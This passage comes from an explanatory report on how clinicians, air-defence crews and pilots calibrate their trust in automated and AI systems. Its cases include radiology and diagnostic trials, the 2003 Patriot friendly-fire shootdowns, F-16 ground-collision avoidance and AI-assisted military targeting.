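| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore miss how much its junior staff had come to depend on the AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and radiologists responded as they did in this study, the least experienced would read about 77% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 80%.

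The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones harming them. The radiologists also had some reason to trust a system that had just been right 10 times in a row. A real product that was wrong this often might not stay in use for long.

Clinicians accept wrong output in practice too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

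Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked about three possible causes of breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. A deliberately biased AI, such as one that over-diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations added, the biased AI still left accuracy 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

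*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion about explanations and adds that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI, and reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. That may be why junior radiologists suffered most, as they were less able to check the suggestion against the image.

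### Physicians and language models

Early trials of language models found a problem similar to the radiologists'. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests larger gains when physicians are trained to use the models.

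Physicians can still make errors after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

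Physicians given error-free ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each case it affected. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice would have done better with none.

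*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, then tested a remedy. 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and traffic light rating for each recommendation. The ratings averaged assessments by three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9.

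This is one of the more encouraging results for calibration in medicine, because the advice was no better. But the group that saw the ratings had more information, as in the icing experiment with pilots. The traffic-light ratings were in effect a second opinion from three other models, so physicians could have gained by following them without judging ChatGPT any more carefully.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Language models trained on similar material may make many of the same natural mistakes, and a traffic light based on their agreement would then stay green on a wrong answer, giving physicians no warning.

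### Does AI weaken the skill to do without it?

Clinicians can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill in colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

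The drop is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study used existing records and had no comparison group of centres that had never adopted the AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly.

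It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or began to search differently. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Doctors used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less actively when it was missing, much as Skitka's students neglected their gauges. Retesting the same doctors after several weeks without the AI would help distinguish these explanations, because a habit of attention should recover faster than a lost skill.

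### Has anyone predicted when clinicians will lose trust?

None of these studies forecast when a particular clinician would lose trust. *Conceptualizing Clinicians' Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Shamszare, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theory. It maps how trust might change with expertise, workload, patient outcomes, the difficulty of the diagnosis and the AI's accuracy. It uses systems thinking, which looks for loops where an effect influences its own cause.

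In one such loop, a doctor who trusts the AI might check it less, notice fewer of its mistakes and so come to trust it more. A heavy workload would speed this up. In another, a patient might come to harm after the AI gives wrong advice. The doctor would then start checking everything and find further mistakes, which would lower trust again. Depending on which loop dominates, doctors using the same AI could end up accepting all of its advice or none of it.

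Shamszare and colleagues propose a conceptual model of what influences trust. It has no equations fitted to clinicians' behaviour, so it cannot be used to predict how many errors it would take for a given doctor to stop using an AI, or how soon that would happen, but it could still guide a test. The hospital system in the lung-clot study already has two years of records showing when nearly 400 radiologists accepted or rejected an AI's reports. Researchers could fit a model to the first year and check whether it predicted whose rejections rose in the second, and whether it did better than assuming that each radiologist would carry on as before.

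### Why calibration is harder on a ward

Workload limits how carefully clinicians can check each alert. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Across all patients, doctors overrode 95% of alerts, and in 37.7% of cases nobody recorded a reason. At the inpatient rate, a doctor who orders 40 drugs in a shift would see about 129 alerts. Spending 15 seconds on each would take about half an hour, and spending two minutes on each would take more than four hours. That doctor would have to dismiss most alerts quickly, whatever they thought of the software.

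Liability can also change what clinicians do without changing how much they trust the AI. Suppose an unnecessary scan costs $500 and a missed clot costs $49,500. By the cost rule used for the gas plant, a doctor should order the scan if the chance of a clot is above 1%. If missing a clot that the AI had flagged would add $50,000 in damages, the threshold falls to 0.5%. The doctor will now act on weaker alerts without trusting the AI any more than before. Doctors have the opposite incentive if they expect to be blamed for harm from a treatment that the AI recommended.

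Delayed and missing outcomes may be the hardest problem, since clinicians can't match their trust to a system's reliability if they don't find out when it was right. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may have gone home before the patient gets worse. One who gives antibiotics to a patient who then recovers can't tell whether the alert was a false alarm or the treatment worked. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even when a definitive test for a chest condition exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. Radiologists are therefore least likely to learn about the cases they wrongly dismiss.

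An alert can help create the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, which an alert prompts them to do. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, so the effect was probably small in their data. A hospital could give clinicians feedback that does not depend on their own response by having independent doctors review a random sample of patients, including some who never triggered an alert, and report the results to the staff who treated them.

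## What has been found in defence?

Clinicians who use sepsis alerts see real cases regularly, but an air defence crew may serve for years without facing an enemy missile. When one seems to appear, the crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

Patriot's radar finds and classifies objects in the sky, and its missiles destroy the hostile ones. It can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise firing, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence systems, much of it as a US Army psychologist. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded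 skies, where it is easier to mistake a friend for an enemy. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

Crews began using the Patriot missile system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the response. The army was so pleased with the results that, in Hawley's view, it came to trust the mode too much. Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. The army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

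### Two friendly aircraft

Sources give different dates for the two shootdowns because both happened soon after midnight local time, when it was still the previous day in London and Washington.

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. A US investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), agreed with the British inquiry that the Patriot crew had fired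 within the rules.

The inquiry found that many other failures contributed to that decision. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery could check only for an encrypted reply, because it had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

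Training also contributed, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that testers already knew Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

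After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 3 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* lists the time as 12.45 a.m.

Hawley explains that Patriot had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher will fire. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

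The standby order shows that commanders already trusted Patriot less. But their safeguard depended on everyone remembering that ordering the system to get ready would also make it fire. As with the autothrottle on Asiana 214, the mistake was about what the automation would do in a particular mode, and a general warning to trust it less might not have prevented it.

### How much of this was over-trust?

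The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Counting the two friendly aircraft it engaged, Patriot was right in nine of 10 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles and wrong in its one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that crews needed trust with high functional specificity, because success against ballistic missiles was little evidence that the system could recognise other threats.

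The Board also says that the automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose that Patriot recognises all nine real missiles but occasionally mistakes a friendly flight for one:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
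| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

Suppose also that failing to stop a missile would kill four soldiers, while a wrong shot would kill two aircrew. Under the rule used for the gas plant, the crew should fire if the alarm has more than a 33% chance of being real. They should therefore hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second.

A crew could hardly learn from experience which case applied. If they watched Patriot classify 100 friendly flights, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes at the higher error rate and a 99% chance at the lower one. Someone with data from many units would have to tell them.

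Investigators inferred the crews' trust from their training and actions because nobody had measured it. Hawley considers over-reliance a major contributor to the shootdowns, but points out that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge of the second engagement for not stopping it after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias.

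*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the system. They left testing with operators until late, when the basic design was too hard to change. Even experienced crews would have had little time or information with which to overrule Patriot. An army project that began by studying operators' alertness widened to cover 20 years of Patriot's development. It warned against blaming operators too much.

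The evidence supports both explanations. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot crew had trusted the system less and waited. But according to the inquiry, a working identification system would also have saved them, without any change in trust. The over-trust came largely from the organisation, so the case is a good example of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

### What changed after the shootdowns

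After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that the military was lucky no more missiles came. The military had gone from misuse of the system to near disuse. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

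The army has accepted that the system can be wrong. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification. But Hawley reports that the training is not much longer than before, and that soldiers still move on before they become truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

British commanders recommended checking every aircraft's identification system after take-off and modifying the Tornado's so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning. These remedies indirectly help Patriot crews calibrate their trust, because they make the lack of a reply better evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

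Two naval accidents described in *Machine Failing* also had more to do with design than with general trust in the machine. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew misread the display and reported a descent, so more trust in the system would not have helped. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times because the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. An engineer who had used similar systems in combat had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing this rate.

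The other accident was closer to disuse. In 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's commander was used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because some of its automatic functions were hard to understand. Backup mode lacked built-in safeguards and let people at different stations take over the steering, which confused the crew about who controlled what.

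### An aircraft that pulls itself up

The US Air Force had to persuade F-16 pilots to trust a system that takes control away from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out from acceleration. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. On its web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

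Pilots can switch the system off, and it can prevent crashes only when it is on. If it were on during 70% of the dangerous moments, it would prevent about 69% of the crashes instead of 98%. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the air safety society ASASI, says the system had been in development since at least 1983 and met fierce resistance from pilots.

Pilots mainly feared that the Air Force's collision avoidance system would take over when they were in no danger. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers addressed this by giving the system three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid a collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots would probably keep a system that interrupted their attacks switched off much of the time.

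To find out when pilots would accept help, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. This gave what the designers call a "nuisance budget":

nuisance budget = last moment at which the aircraft can clear the ground − earliest moment at which pilots would not mind it taking over

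If a pilot would accept a recovery that starts up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, the system can act at any time in those 1.5 seconds without annoying the pilot. A warning would have been less useful, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to it and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

The system also shows two arrows, called chevrons, on the pilot's display. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the aircraft is about to take over. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the arrows helped them anticipate what the system would do. But the most important influence on their trust was that the system avoided false alarms. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which was the one they had learned to fly themselves.

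This trust had a sound basis. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of real flying, the true failure rate is unlikely to be more than about one in 560 recoveries.

### How operational pilots came to trust it

Test pilots had far more experience with the system than the pilots who would use it in service. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises surveys and interviews from a 2015–2018 study of F-16 pilots. The last column apparently gives the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

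| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots kept a healthy scepticism and often blamed faults on the hardware. The researchers judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately.

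The turning point came in the second year, when a video showed the system saving a student pilot. Lyons described the video as "kind of legendary" by the third year. Pilots had also become used to the recovery manoeuvre through a related function they could trigger themselves.

One rescue is good evidence that a system can work but weak evidence of how often it fails. Here, the tests and later rescues supported the same conclusion as the video, but a dramatic rescue by a less reliable system might have raised trust just as much.

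The study is among the best evidence on how trust develops outside a laboratory, but it cannot separate the causes of the rise. Pilots gained experience and heard about rescues while engineers used the study's results to improve the system. The survey sample also shrank by almost half, so the pilots in the third year may have differed from those in the first. Because trust started below what the tests justified, the rise probably improved calibration, but the surveys did not measure whether pilots knew which crashes the system could not prevent.

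High trust could also encourage pilots to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively if they thought the system would always save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, units had made the chevrons part of training and operations for strafing, in which pilots dive towards targets on the ground. This may have made the dives safer by showing pilots when to pull out, or encouraged them to go lower. Comparing pull-out heights before and after pilots had the chevrons would help to show which.

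The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Four rescues had been reported by May 2016. The rescues measure what the system can do, but trust contributed too, because pilots who trusted the system kept it switched on. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week.

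### Trusting an AI in a dogfight

Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds, but newer AI systems can fly for much longer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme to develop AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight. In early flights with the University of Iowa, the pilot being studied sat in the back of a small jet while sensors recorded the pilot's bodily responses. A safety pilot in front carried out the AI's commands, so the AI seemed to be flying.

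In 2024, DARPA reported that AI software had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. The lack of overrides is encouraging evidence about the AI's flying but a poor measure of trust, because a safety pilot who distrusted the AI might still leave it on as long as it flew safely.

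In combat, deciding how much attention to give the AI would be the harder problem. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes an experiment on an AI-assisted fighter cockpit that sought ways to help pilots divide their attention between watching the automation and other tasks without adding to their workload.

Fighter pilots can distinguish between reliable and unreliable drones of the same kind. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment with both. The unreliable drone increased pilots' mental workload, but there was no evidence that bad experiences with it lowered their trust in the others. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautions that this result needs replicating. Muir and Moray found the same pattern with separate equipment in their simulated plant.

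Behaviour is less informative about trust when pilots are busy. In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again*, fighter pilots flew a mission with an aid that suggested routes past enemy defences, and followed its routes for 62% to 73% of the flying time. The researchers counted failing to update the route when needed as over-trust, but a pilot might also have been too busy or have forgotten. The supposed over-trust did not stop any of the pilots from completing the mission.

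In September 2026, Defense One and Defense News reported on an argument within the US Air Force about how far to trust AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people's knowledge of AI related to their reliance on it in a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task much like the one that went wrong with Patriot. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a person.

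People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

If soldiers behave similarly, a brief introduction to AI could make over-reliance worse. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, with no military training and no lives at stake. An army could test this by randomly giving some recruits a short course and others a longer one, then planting errors in the advice they receive.

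### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has again raised the question of over-reliance. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

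The three reported causes would need different remedies. If old intelligence still listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the information correctly and still recommended the wrong target. If people ignored a warning, they already had a reason to doubt the target. Over-reliance would mean that someone accepted the system's output without checking it when the stakes required a check. All three could have happened together.

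The speed of the campaign also does not show whether anyone over-trusted Maven. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before. To judge this, investigators would need to know what Maven showed, what other evidence people had, and how long they spent checking.

### What secrecy does to calibration

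Military crews often have to rely on others for evidence about their equipment, and secrecy can keep that evidence from them. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot report and classified the rest. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database reports that the US military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Publishing a weapon's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them, but crews cannot allow for weaknesses they don't know about.

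Investigations can also leave out part of the explanation. *Machine Failing* argues that accident boards, usually made up of military operators, tend to avoid examining how a system's design came about. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* never mentions the company that developed its combat system. If investigators blame the crew for a design fault, the next crew may believe they can safely trust the system as long as they are careful.

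The military can share useful evidence without publishing everything, as it did with Auto GCAS. Little was known about activations outside testing before the study of F-16 pilots, and the researchers passed their findings to engineers and others responsible for the system. Patriot crews could similarly benefit from a regular classified briefing on how often each type of classification had been wrong, in which conditions, and how many of those errors other crews had caught.
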